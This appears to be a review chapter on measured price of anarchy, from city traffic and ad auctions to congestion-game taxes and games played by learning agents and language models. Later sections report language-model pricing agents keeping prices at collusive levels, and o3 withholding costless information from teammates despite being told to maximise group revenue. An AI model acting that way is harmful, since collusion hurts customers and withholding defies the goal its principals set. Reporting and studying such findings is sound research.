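Few published measurements of the price of anarchy come from a search for the worst equilibrium. Some studies compare what people did with an estimated optimum, and others compute one equilibrium of a model. If the optimum is right, a single equilibrium can understate the price of anarchy but not overstate it. Observed behaviour can also overstate it, because people who haven't reached an equilibrium may do worse than they would at any equilibrium.

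Road traffic is a convenient place to start because the standard model has only one equilibrium. If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and the delay on every road rises with its traffic, only one pattern of flows leaves no driver with a faster route, so a program that finds an equilibrium has also found the worst one.

### Models of city roads

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) computed this equilibrium for the main roads of Boston, London and New York. The paper explains the method with two roads. Crossing a short bridge takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and a long freeway always takes 10 minutes. With 10 cars, everyone takes the bridge and the total travel time is 100 minutes. If half took the freeway, the total would be 75, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. In this model, the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3 on any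 network where the delay on a road with traffic $x$ is $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ nonnegative. The higher limit of 5/2 for congestion games applies when each user is a noticeable part of the traffic.

If $f$ is the flow on a road and $l(f)$ its delay, the equilibrium and the optimum solve two similar problems:

$$\text{equilibrium: } \min \sum_{\text{roads}} \int_0^{f} l(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{optimum: } \min \sum_{\text{roads}} f\,l(f).$$

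Both are convex for typical road delays, so standard software can solve them. For the city roads, Youn and colleagues used a delay formula from civil engineering,

$$l(f) = \frac{d}{v}\left[1 + 0.2\left(\frac{f}{p}\right)^{10}\right],$$

where $d$ is the road's length, $v$ the speed limit and $p$ its capacity. A road at capacity takes 20% longer than an empty one, and a road at one and a half times capacity takes more than twelve times as long.

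| City | Intersections | Road links | Trip | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 88 | 246 | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 |
| London | 82 | 217 | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 |
| New York | 125 | 319 | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 |

The models use real street maps but simulated traffic. In each city, every car makes the same trip, and the Boston model gives every road the same speed limit. The ratios are also the highest across traffic levels, 1.30 in Boston at 10,000 vehicles an hour and 1.28 in New York at 12,000.

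*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the same pattern in all three cities: the ratio is 1 in light traffic, goes up and down at intermediate volumes and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. The two-road example is simpler, but its ratio also starts and ends near 1. With up to 5 cars, it is best for everyone to take the bridge, and everyone does. The ratio peaks at 4/3 with 10 cars, then falls to 1.14 with 20 and 1.03 with 100, because most cars have to take the freeway in any case. A low ratio can therefore mean that traffic is light or so heavy that coordination hardly helps.

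Youn and colleagues also closed each road in turn. In Boston, closing any one of six links reduced travel time at equilibrium, an effect known as Braess's paradox. They found seven such links in London and twelve in New York. Closing a road can't improve the optimum, since a coordinator could already leave that road empty. Each of these closures therefore lowers the price of anarchy. The links depend on the trip studied, and a road that slows that trip may speed up another.

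### Massachusetts highways

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from recorded traffic. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012, along with road capacities. They worked backwards from these data:

1. Convert speeds into flows, and assume that the flows are an equilibrium.
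2. Estimate how many vehicles travel between each pair of places.
3. Find the delay function that makes the observed flows as close to an equilibrium as possible.
4. Adjust the estimated demand until the model's equilibrium roughly matches the flows.
5. Compute the flows that minimise total travel time, and compare the two totals.

In evening traffic in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, with 24, 74 and 258 links. At that ratio, perfect coordination would have cut total travel time by about a third. Daily values varied much more than the averages. On the 74-link network, some were close to 1 and others above 2.2, and they had no obvious correlation with the values for the 258-link network on the same days.

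The study doesn't test whether drivers were at an equilibrium. The third step estimates delays that make their choices appear rational, so time that drivers lost through ignorance or habit can be counted in the measured price of anarchy. Zhang and colleagues tested the delay estimates on a benchmark network for Anaheim, where the true function is known, and recovered it closely. When they started from demands within 20% of the true ones, adjusting the demands more than halved the mismatch in flows but brought the demands only slightly closer to their true values.

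### Singapore commuters

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) measured individual trips by 15,875 Singapore students, who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. For each morning trip to school, the researchers compared the recorded travel time with the time Google's directions service gave for the same trip in free-flowing traffic. They did not compute an equilibrium or an optimum.

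The total recorded time was 1.34 times the free-flow time. No coordinator could make the trips faster than on empty roads, so the loss from selfish routing in the recorded traffic was at most 34%. This is an upper limit on the price of anarchy only if the recorded traffic was the worst equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues consider the ratio of recorded to free-flow time useful in itself, because in a traffic jam that no coordinator could fix, it stays high while the price of anarchy falls towards 1.

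The ratio was 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The average free-flow car trip took less than 12 minutes, so a few minutes of parking or walking included in the recorded trip would noticeably raise the car ratio.

Among the students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also took the same route. To estimate regret, Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest one who lived nearby, left at about the same time and travelled to the same school by the same means. Students who weren't the fastest took about 6 minutes longer on average, and a typical trip lasted 29 minutes. This estimate could be too low because it leaves out faster routes that no comparable student used, or too high because it counts differences in walking speed and sensor errors as regret. The traffic was stable from day to day, but the data don't establish that it was close to a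 Nash equilibrium.

*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, put the overall ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. The upper figure uses light-traffic times as the benchmark, as does the later figure of 1.34. The lower figure uses Google's slowest times, and is a valid lower limit only if a coordinator could achieve times at least that short. Much of the increase from 1.22 to 1.34 probably comes from public transport, where the ratio rose from about 1 to 1.18. The later version excludes waiting time from the ideal trip, so waiting raises the ratio, even though a passenger waiting for a bus isn't necessarily losing time to other people's selfish choices.

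For cars, the Singapore limit of 1.86 is compatible with the Massachusetts average of 1.5. Both are well below the theoretical maximum of about 2.15 for delays that rise with the fourth power of traffic, a common model of real roads. Monnot and colleagues calculate that a ratio of 2.15 would have added 17 minutes to the average trip they measured. On the Massachusetts evenings when the ratio was above 2.2, it exceeded that maximum. Either the fitted delays rise more steeply than the fourth power, or the flows on those evenings weren't an equilibrium, or the fitted demand was too low.

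### A welfare guarantee from auction bids

Welfare is harder to measure in an auction because bidders don't reveal what the item is worth to them. Welfare here is the value of the item to whoever wins it, which equals the bidders' profits plus the seller's revenue. In *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015) bound the welfare loss without estimating those values or computing an equilibrium. They assume only that the recorded bids come from some equilibrium, and their guarantee covers every equilibrium that could have produced those bids.

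The simplest case is a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at $v$ and earns $u$ on average. A bid of $z$ would win with some probability $G(z)$, which depends only on the rivals' bids. At an equilibrium no bid can earn more than $u$, so

$$(v - z)\,G(z) \le u, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G(z) \le \frac{u}{v-z}.$$

A bidder who earns little despite valuing the item highly must be facing high rival bids. Let $T$ be the average of the highest rival bid. Integrating $1 - G(z)$ gives

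$$T \ge v - u - u\ln\frac{v}{u}.$$

For any positive number $\mu$, it follows that

$$u + \frac{T}{\mu} \ge \frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}\,v.$$

Now apply this to the bidder who values the item most and ought to win. Let $\mu$ be the largest $T$ faced by any bidder, divided by the seller's average revenue. Then $T/\mu$ is at most the revenue, so the left-hand side is at most total welfare. The right-hand side, averaged over many auctions, is a fixed fraction of the best achievable welfare. Hence

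$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{\mu}{1-e^{-\mu}}.$$

Both parts of $\mu$ are averages that an analyst can compute from the bids. In a first-price auction $\mu$ can't exceed 1, so even without data the price of anarchy is at most about 1.58. Data can lower this limit. For example, if two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value at equilibrium. The average rival bid is 1/4 and the average revenue is 1/3, so $\mu = 3/4$ and the limit is 1.42. The true ratio is 1, because the bidder with the higher value always wins. Since the method gives only an upper limit, a high result doesn't mean that the loss is large.

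In the older approach, the analyst infers each bidder's value from its bid, which requires stronger assumptions and more data. A tenfold gain in accuracy takes about a thousand times as many auctions with this approach, but about a hundred times as many with the direct bound.

Hoy and colleagues applied a more general version of the method to search advertising on Bing. They took a week of auctions for each of eleven search phrases and replayed them with every possible bid from each advertiser, in steps of one cent. The replays showed what each advertiser would have had to pay for any share of the clicks. The general version uses this price in place of the highest rival bid.

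| Search phrases | Guaranteed share of the best welfare | Upper limit on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the eleven | 78% to 83% | 1.20 to 1.28 |
| Another | 51% | 1.97 |
| The weakest | 32% | 3.1 |

The researchers describe the average guarantee as about 80%, but the plain mean of the eleven figures is 73%. These point estimates don't account for sampling error, but they are still informative because theory alone gives no guarantee for this auction. Bing ranked advertisers by scores that could differ from how likely users were to click on their ads, and when they do, the worst-case ratio has no limit. Even if the scores had matched the click probabilities, theory would have guaranteed only about 34%.

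The Bing guarantees don't cover equilibria in which the same advertisers would have bid differently. One of those equilibria could be much worse, and that week's bids would not show it.

### Credit networks

In simulated economies, the analyst knows everyone's payoffs and can calculate welfare directly. *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015) uses empirical games to study agents who decide how much credit to offer each other. Two agents who don't trust each other can still trade if a chain of credit connects them, with each agent accepting an IOU from the one before. Offering credit makes profitable trades possible, but the lender loses money if the borrower defaults.

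Dandekar and colleagues found that self-interested agents form networks that achieve a high fraction of the available value, if that value is large enough for any network to form. *Strategic Payment Routing in Financial Credit Networks* adds that these networks still fall short of the optimum, because offering credit also benefits others.

An example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a credit line brings the lender 2 in profit and other agents another 2, but costs the lender 3 in expected defaults. The group would gain 1, but the lender would lose 1, so the lender doesn't offer credit and the group's gain is lost. If every trade becomes twice as profitable, the lender gains 1 and offers the credit. That removes the loss in this example, but in a larger network some lines would still benefit the group and not the lender.

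This shortfall arises from the lenders' incentives, so it can affect good equilibria as well as bad ones. *Selfishly Prepaying in Financial Credit Networks*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, addresses the worst case more directly by analysing the price of anarchy of a game in which firms can settle their debts early.

Reports on other market simulations describe harmful behaviour without giving a ratio. Wellman and colleagues mention a competition between trading programs in a simulated supply chain. Its 2003 tournament had bouts of ruinous price cutting, which an empirical game of the programs' purchasing strategies helped explain.

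### One hundred thousand random games

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, found the worst pure-strategy equilibrium in every game they tested. They generated 100,000 congestion games, each with four users and ten resources. Each user had three options, and each option used one or two randomly chosen resources. Each resource had a random coefficient between 0 and 1, and its cost to each of its users was that coefficient multiplied by the number of users sharing it. They could check every combination of choices because each game had only 81.

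In theory, games of this type can have a price of anarchy of up to 2.5 and a price of stability of up to 1.577. All the random games were well below these limits. Games with a higher price of anarchy tended to have a lower price of stability.

No single game can reach both limits. Chandan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{price of stability} \le \frac{13}{3} - \frac{4}{3} \times \text{price of anarchy},$$

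which is stricter than the general limit of 1.577 once the price of anarchy exceeds about 2.07. At 2.25, the price of stability can be at most 4/3. At 2.5, it must be 1, so a game with the worst possible bad equilibrium also has an equilibrium that is optimal.

A game with three users reaches this extreme. Each user has a home with two resources, $g$ and $h$, and the homes form a circle. The cost of a resource to each of its users is the number of people using it. A user can take both resources at home, or take $g$ at the next home and $h$ at both of the other homes. If everyone stays home, each user has a cost of 2, and this is an equilibrium. If everyone goes away, each user has a cost of 1 for $g$ and 2 for each $h$, a total of 5. A user who returned home alone would share $g$ with one other person and $h$ with two, for a cost of $2 + 3 = 5$. Switching doesn't lower the user's cost, so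 this is also an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is $5/2 = 2.5$.

The random sample couldn't have included this game, because one of its options uses three resources. Random games help estimate typical losses, but they can easily miss the carefully balanced structures that produce the largest losses.

### Lowering one ratio can raise the other

The same paper also examines what happens when a designer tries to lower the price of anarchy by adding a tax or rebate to each resource. Each tax or rebate depends only on that resource's cost function and its number of users. These payments affect users' choices but don't count towards the total cost. Chandan and colleagues measure each scheme by its guarantees, meaning the highest price of anarchy and the highest price of stability in any game of a given type.

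| Cost of a resource with $x$ users | Scheme | Highest price of anarchy | Highest price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ax + b$ | No taxes | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| $ax + b$ | Taxes that minimise the price of anarchy | 2.012 | 2.012 |
| Quadratic | No taxes | 9.58 | 2.36 |
| Quadratic | Taxes that minimise the price of anarchy | 5.10 | 5.10 |

Minimising the price of anarchy makes the two guarantees equal because the scheme that does so makes crowding seem less costly to users than it is. For example, if a resource costs each user 1, 2 or 3 when it has one, two or three users, solving the paper's optimisation problem gives payments of about 1, 1.50 and 2.02 after rebates.

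In the game with three homes, this removes the bad equilibrium and leaves only the optimal one. A user who is away has a cost of $1 + 1.50 + 1.50 = 4.00$ and could reduce it to $1.50 + 2.02 = 3.52$ by returning home alone, so users go home.

But the same rebates can create a bad equilibrium in other cases. Suppose three users can share one resource of this kind, and two of them also have a private alternative that costs 2.1. The best arrangement is for both to use their alternatives, at a total cost of $1 + 2.1 + 2.1 = 5.2$. Without taxes, only one uses the alternative, and the total is 6.1. With the rebates, sharing never costs a user more than 2.02, which is less than 2.1, so all three share the resource and the total cost is 9. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability rises from 1.17 to 1.73.

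A marginal-cost toll instead charges each user for the delay they impose on the others, so users of the resource pay 1, 3 or 5.

| Scheme | Price of anarchy with three homes | Price of stability with private alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| Taxes that minimise the price of anarchy | 1 | 1.73 |
| Marginal-cost toll | 2.5 | 1 |

With this toll, users away from home pay 7 and would pay 8 if they returned alone, so the bad equilibrium remains. But the toll also makes the optimum an equilibrium in any congestion game. Chandan and colleagues prove that no other scheme of this kind, apart from rescaled versions of this one, guarantees a price of stability of 1.

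Their general proof uses a larger version of the second game. Let $b(x)$ be the true cost of the shared resource to each of its $x$ users, and $F(x)$ what each of them pays under the scheme that minimises the price of anarchy. Of $n$ users, $y$ have no alternative, and the others each have a private one that costs slightly more than $F(n)$. Chandan and colleagues show that $F$ never falls as users join, so sharing always looks cheaper and everyone sharing is the only equilibrium. Its cost relative to the arrangement in which everyone with an alternative uses it approaches

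$$\frac{n\,b(n)}{(n-y)\,F(n) + y\,b(y)}.$$

For some choice of $y$, this ratio equals the lowest price of anarchy that any such scheme can guarantee. The game has only one equilibrium, so its price of stability is just as high. The proof works for any cost that never falls as use grows and whose increases never get smaller.

When a system has several equilibria, its designer has to decide whether to protect users from the worst one or improve the best one. Minimising the price of anarchy can make the outcome worse if users would have found a good equilibrium without help. This conflict can't arise in Youn and colleagues' traffic model because it has only one equilibrium, which they note a marginal-cost toll makes optimal.

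Some compromise taxes lower either the highest price of anarchy or the highest price of stability without raising the other. For costs of the form $ax + b$, Chandan and colleagues found taxes that lower the highest price of stability from 1.577 to at most 1.418 while keeping the price of anarchy at 2.5 or less. Other taxes lower the highest price of anarchy from 2.5 to at most 2.381 while keeping the price of stability at 1.577 or less. The gains are larger when costs rise more steeply. For fourth-degree polynomials, taxes lower the highest price of anarchy from about 268 to at most 89 without raising the price of stability.

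## What has been measured among learning agents and language models?

Taxes and rebates change agents' incentives from outside, but learning agents can also change their own by sharing rewards. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), a method first released in 2020, uses an estimate of the price of anarchy to decide how much the agents should share.

### Agents that share their losses

Each agent in D3C has a loss, such as travel time, and reduces it in small steps by following its slope downhill. The true price of anarchy is too hard to compute during training. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local version, which considers only the strategies on the line between the agents' current joint strategy and their next one. For a short step of length $\Delta t$, the local price of anarchy is at most about

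$$\max_i \left\{ 1 + \Delta t \,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i + \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i \rVert^2}{\bar\mu f_i}\right) \right\},$$

where $f_i$ is agent $i$'s loss, $\nabla_{x_i} f_i$ is its slope in the agent's own strategy, and $\bar\mu$ is a constant that the user sets.

An agent that moved alone would reduce its loss at a rate equal to the squared slope. If $\bar\mu = 1$, the two terms therefore add up to the rate at which the other agents' moves raise agent $i$'s loss, as a fraction of that loss. The bound is 1 when the other agents' moves, taken together, raise no agent's loss.

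To lower the bound, each agent can assign part of its loss to the others, who then try to reduce it too. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss, and its shares always sum to 100%, so the total loss stays the same. An agent changes its shares if its loss is rising and keeps them if its loss is falling. In larger environments, where agents can't compute these slopes, each one tries a random change to its shares for a while and moves them the opposite way if its loss goes up.

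One test used a traffic network in which four drivers split evenly over two routes and each take 65 minutes. When a shortcut is added, selfish drivers all use it and each take 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Drivers using D3C brought the average ratio close to 1. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, D3C lowered the ratio from 10/9 to 1.

Gemp and colleagues couldn't compute the price of anarchy in their larger environments, so they compared D3C with fully cooperative agents, which were trained to maximise the total reward. In Coins, two agents collect coins, and when one takes the other's coin, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. D3C's total reward came close to that of the fully cooperative agents. In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Two of the fully cooperative agents always cleaned while the other three ate. With D3C,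 the agents took turns and all earned some reward.

These outcomes are stable only while the agents keep sharing. In the traffic network, a driver who again cared only about their own travel time would take the shortcut. Sharing also doesn't help in the three-protocol game, because both agents already earn the same payoff. Mixing their rewards can't change which protocol either prefers, so two agents on C stay on C. When both are on C, neither agent's loss is changing, and the slopes are also zero under a standard way of representing strategies. The local bound is therefore 1, although the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 5.

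Phi-Actor-Critic, the later method from Lee and colleagues, keeps the original payoffs and limits regret instead. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) also reports the price of anarchy of the games its agents play. In a road network with two starting points, a new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400 and the price of anarchy from 1 to 1.33. In a model of the Amsterdam metro, the price of anarchy is 1 before and after two extensions, but the gap in costs between starting points falls from 27 to about 4.5. A price of anarchy based on total cost doesn't reflect this improvement in fairness.

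### Empirical games between language models

No published study appears to report a price of anarchy for agents run by language models. The closest design is the empirical game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues. Two agents negotiate how to divide items that they value differently. The strategies in the game are nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and some simple hand-written rules. Smithline and colleagues found equilibria of this game and measured regret, welfare and envy-freeness, meaning that neither agent would rather have the other's share.

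OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Testing the language models only against each other would have missed those weaknesses.

The researchers measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded games, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the results for each sample. The spread of the results reflects noise in the payoffs, but not the effect of strategies missing from the table. If a small change in payoffs creates or removes an equilibrium, as in the two-by-two game of Cousins and colleagues, the results can fall into two clusters, and their average would not describe either cluster.

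Estimating the price of anarchy from such a table would also require the best achievable total. The simulator stores what each item is worth to each agent, so an analyst can calculate this total by assigning every item to the agent who values it most. *CoopEval* (2026) builds similar tables for social dilemmas, with each player choosing a language model to play on its behalf.

Total welfare does not measure how the gains from a negotiation are divided. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 models. More capable models created more joint value, but also took more of it from weaker opponents.

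### Pricing programs that keep prices high

In pricing games, the equilibrium that is worst for customers may be the best one for firms. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether two self-interested firms would choose programs that keep prices high. They trained 1,000 pricing programs in pairs with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, and grouped them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they resisted exploitation. They combined these groups with different learning speeds and added one untrained strategy, which gave ten strategies for an empirical game. Each match paired programs that had not trained together and lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

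Luo and colleagues score collusion from 0%, where firms earn the competitive profit, to 100%, where they earn as much as a monopoly. When both firms had a cost of 1, one pure equilibrium scored about 70% and a mixed one about 50%. An analyst looking for harm to customers would report the pure equilibrium, but the mixed one is worse for the firms. The best joint profit is at most 1.43 times what the firms earn at the pure equilibrium and at most twice what they earn at the mixed one. When one firm had lower costs than the other, collusion no longer persisted.

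The researchers measured regret against the strategies in the table. When they included programs that began with more pessimistic estimates of future profit in another table, they no longer listed the 70% profile among the pure equilibria, and collusion was lower overall. The original equilibrium was therefore stable only against the first ten strategies. Luo and colleagues also found at least one collusive equilibrium among strategies based on language models when costs were equal.

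Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a simpler market in which two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Before testing language models, they ran seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, ten times each for ten million periods. Prices ended close to the competitive level in 25 pairings. They were higher in the other three, which were also the only pairings in which the firms could gain more than 5% of the monopoly profit, summed over both firms, by changing their prices unilaterally, so by this test the high prices were not a one-period equilibrium.

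Two copies of the UCB algorithm, which favours options that might turn out well, set the highest prices. Their prices averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest allowed price. Demand in this market doesn't depend on price, so the size of the loss depends entirely on whose welfare is counted.

| Whose welfare counts | Best divided by achieved, prices at 0.93 | Best divided by achieved, prices at 0.126 |
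|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1.08 | 7.9 |
| Customers | 14.3 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The second price, 0.126, is close to the top of the range that Bichler and colleagues count as competitive. Neither price reduces the combined welfare of firms and customers, because a higher price only moves money from customers to firms.

In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language-model agents could keep prices high against each other when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every period. They moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary of past results and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues caution that the resulting price patterns need not be equilibria and can keep changing. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) also reports prices above the Nash level, in an exploratory experiment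 with the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

### Sharing a resource with and without a hint

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Google's Gemini Pro in two games with known equilibria. One was the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource in proportion to agents' bids. With two agents who value the whole resource at 2, agent $i$ earns

$$\frac{2x_i}{x_1 + x_2} - x_i,$$

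where $x_i$ is its bid. The other was a version of Cournot competition, in which each agent chooses a quantity $x_i$ and earns $15x_i - x_i(x_1 + x_2)$. When the prompt asked agents to consider only the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. Prompts about many rounds could produce cooperation.

| Game | Outcome | Actions | Payoffs | Best total divided by achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
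| Kelly | Nash equilibrium | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Kelly | Early in a cooperative run | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 and 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Cournot | Nash equilibrium | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 | 1.125 |
| Cournot | Fifth round of a repeated game | 3.75 and 3.75 | 28.1 and 28.1 | 1 |

In the Kelly game, the cooperative prompt told agents that everyone would do better by lowering their bids and instructed them to punish an opponent who didn't. The result therefore shows that the model can follow this advice, but not that it would cooperate without it.

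The ratio of 2 also counts bids as a loss. If the group includes the seller, every division of the resource is worth 2 in total, and the Nash equilibrium is already optimal. The agents' cooperation then only moves money from the seller to the bidders.

Yao and colleagues tested whether cooperation in the Cournot game was stable by making one agent raise its quantity. The other agent retaliated in that round and returned to cooperating after the first backed down. But cooperation faded near the end of the game, and in the last round an agent played its best response. An agent that chose a quantity of 5.625 while the other stayed at 3.75 would gain about 3.5 in that round, so the cooperative outcome isn't a one-round equilibrium. Each one-round game has only one equilibrium, so a search for a worse one would have found nothing.

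### When helping costs nothing

Self-interest can't explain every poor result. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a language model exchange information for 20 rounds. An agent earns money by completing tasks, each of which needs four of the game's 100 pieces of information. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A scripted policy that requests, shares and submits everything it can completes 204 tasks. The eight models tested, all from 2025, completed far fewer.

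| Model | Tasks completed | 204 divided by tasks completed | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 1.3 | 108% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 1.5 | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 2.0 | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 2.2 | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 2.6 | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 3.3 | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 5.9 | 60% | 45% |
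| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 17.3 | 77% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 100% because it also sent information that nobody had requested.

To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the scripted total. When the system made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with.

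Yadav and colleagues didn't test whether these outcomes were equilibria, but the rules can be used to work out part of the answer. Suppose agents care only about their own revenue. Everyone refusing every request is then an equilibrium, because an agent that starts sharing gains nothing. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that it already holds all four pieces for a given task is about 1 in 19,000. With two tasks per agent, the expected total if everyone refuses is about 0.001 tasks, so the price of anarchy is roughly 190,000. Everyone sharing is also an equilibrium, because an agent that starts refusing gains nothing either, and the price of stability is about 1.

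The models' results fall between these extremes, and at least some of them aren't equilibria. Agents running o3 submitted fewer than half of the tasks they were ready to submit, and those running GPT-4.1-mini submitted only 11%. They could have raised their own revenue and the group's by submitting the rest. The ratio of 204 to their output therefore reflects mistakes as well as bad incentives, so it isn't a price of anarchy.

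Paying the sender 10% of a task's value for each piece shared gives even a selfish agent a reason to help, which removes the equilibrium where everyone refuses. With this bonus, o3's output nearly tripled to about 100 tasks, half of the scripted total. GPT-5-mini doubled its output without any payment when given explicit instructions to request, share and submit.

### How group size selects a convention

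In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied which of two equilibria a group reaches. Randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five interactions. The researchers recorded how likely each of four language models was to choose each word after every possible history, so they could simulate thousands of agents without running the models again.

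Larger groups were more predictable. With the words "White" and "African", groups based on GPT-4o that reached agreement chose "African" more often as they grew:

| Number of agents | Share of agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A group's choice can also differ from what its members initially prefer. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent or a small group may therefore fail to predict what a large group will do.

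Agents score the same for agreeing on either word, so the ratio of best to achieved welfare is 1 whenever they agree. Welfare is lost when they fail to agree, as happened in some large Llama groups with "old" and "young" and with "less" and "more". If agents in such a group chose each word half the time, they would average 25 points instead of 100, a ratio of 4. That mixture is also the worst Nash equilibrium of the two-agent game.

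Flint and colleagues tested stability by calculating whether a very large group would return to agreement after a small disturbance. For many combinations of model and word pair, agreement on one of the words was unstable, even though it is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switched alone would lose 50 points per interaction instead of gaining 100. The models' habits can therefore move a group out of a Nash equilibrium.

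The same habits could lead a group to a convention with a lower payoff, but the experiment couldn't show this because its two words always have equal payoffs. *DICE* (2026) examines the welfare lost by repeatedly selecting a worse equilibrium. If the chance of selecting it never falls below $p$ and its welfare is lower by $\Delta$, the expected loss is at least $p\Delta$ per round, so the expected total keeps growing. In the three-protocol game, agents that reached C 6.9% of the time and A otherwise would lose an average of about 0.55 per round, even though every outcome they reached was an equilibrium.

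## Do learning agents end up in the worst equilibrium?

Finding the worst equilibrium is a useful warning only if agents could end up there. Piliouras and colleagues argue that agents who learn from experience move away from the equilibria behind the best-known price-of-anarchy bounds. If learning agents moved away from harmful equilibria in general, a search would mostly find outcomes that never happen.

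### An equilibrium that repels learners

The argument starts from the proof that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 in congestion games with costs $ax+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative. Let $s$ be an equilibrium and $s^*$ the optimum. No agent gains by switching alone to its part of the optimum, so

$$C(s) \;\le\; \sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \tfrac53\, C(s^*) + \tfrac13\, C(s).$$

The second inequality holds in every game of this type, and rearranging gives $C(s) \le \tfrac52\, C(s^*)$. The ratio $C(s)/C(s^*)$ can reach 5/2 only if both inequalities are equalities, and the first is an equality only if every agent is exactly indifferent between staying and switching.

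The game with three homes reaches a price of anarchy of 5/2. Each user's cost is 2 if everyone stays home and 5 if everyone goes away. Everyone going away is an equilibrium because a user who returned home alone would still have a cost of 5.

Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the probabilities that the three users stay home. User 1 then expects to pay

$$\text{away: } 5 + q_2, \qquad \text{home: } 5 - q_2 - 2q_3.$$

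User 1's cost is $2q_2 + 2q_3$ higher when going away than when staying home. The difference is zero if both other users are certain to be away; otherwise, user 1 does better at home. The same is true of users 2 and 3.

Congestion games have a potential, a single number that changes by exactly as much as the cost of any user who switches. Here it is

$$\Phi = 12 - 2\,(q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3).$$

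| Users at home | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

Users who keep adjusting to lower their own costs also lower the potential. If all three start with some chance of staying home, the potential starts below 12 and only falls, so they can never reach the bad equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues call such an equilibrium a strict saddle, meaning that the potential is flat at that point but curves downwards in at least one direction. In this game the potential would rise only if one user's probability of staying home went up while another's went below zero. That is impossible, so the potential is flat or falls in every possible direction.

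They also analyse a network with four agents that reaches the same bound. Its bad equilibrium is a saddle point between the optimum and some even more congested states. Some learning paths lead to it, but their starting points have zero total volume. The proof covers learning rules that can still move at full speed when an agent is playing a pure strategy. Replicator dynamics slow to a stop at pure strategies, and for such rules the general theorem proves only that the equilibrium is unstable.

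Agents can take a long time to leave an unstable equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, if the three users all stay home with the same probability $q$, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 4q^2(1-q).$$

$q$ takes about 26 units of time to reach 50% if it starts from 1%, and about 251 if it starts from 0.1%. In a shorter simulation, the users would appear to have settled on the outcome that costs 15.

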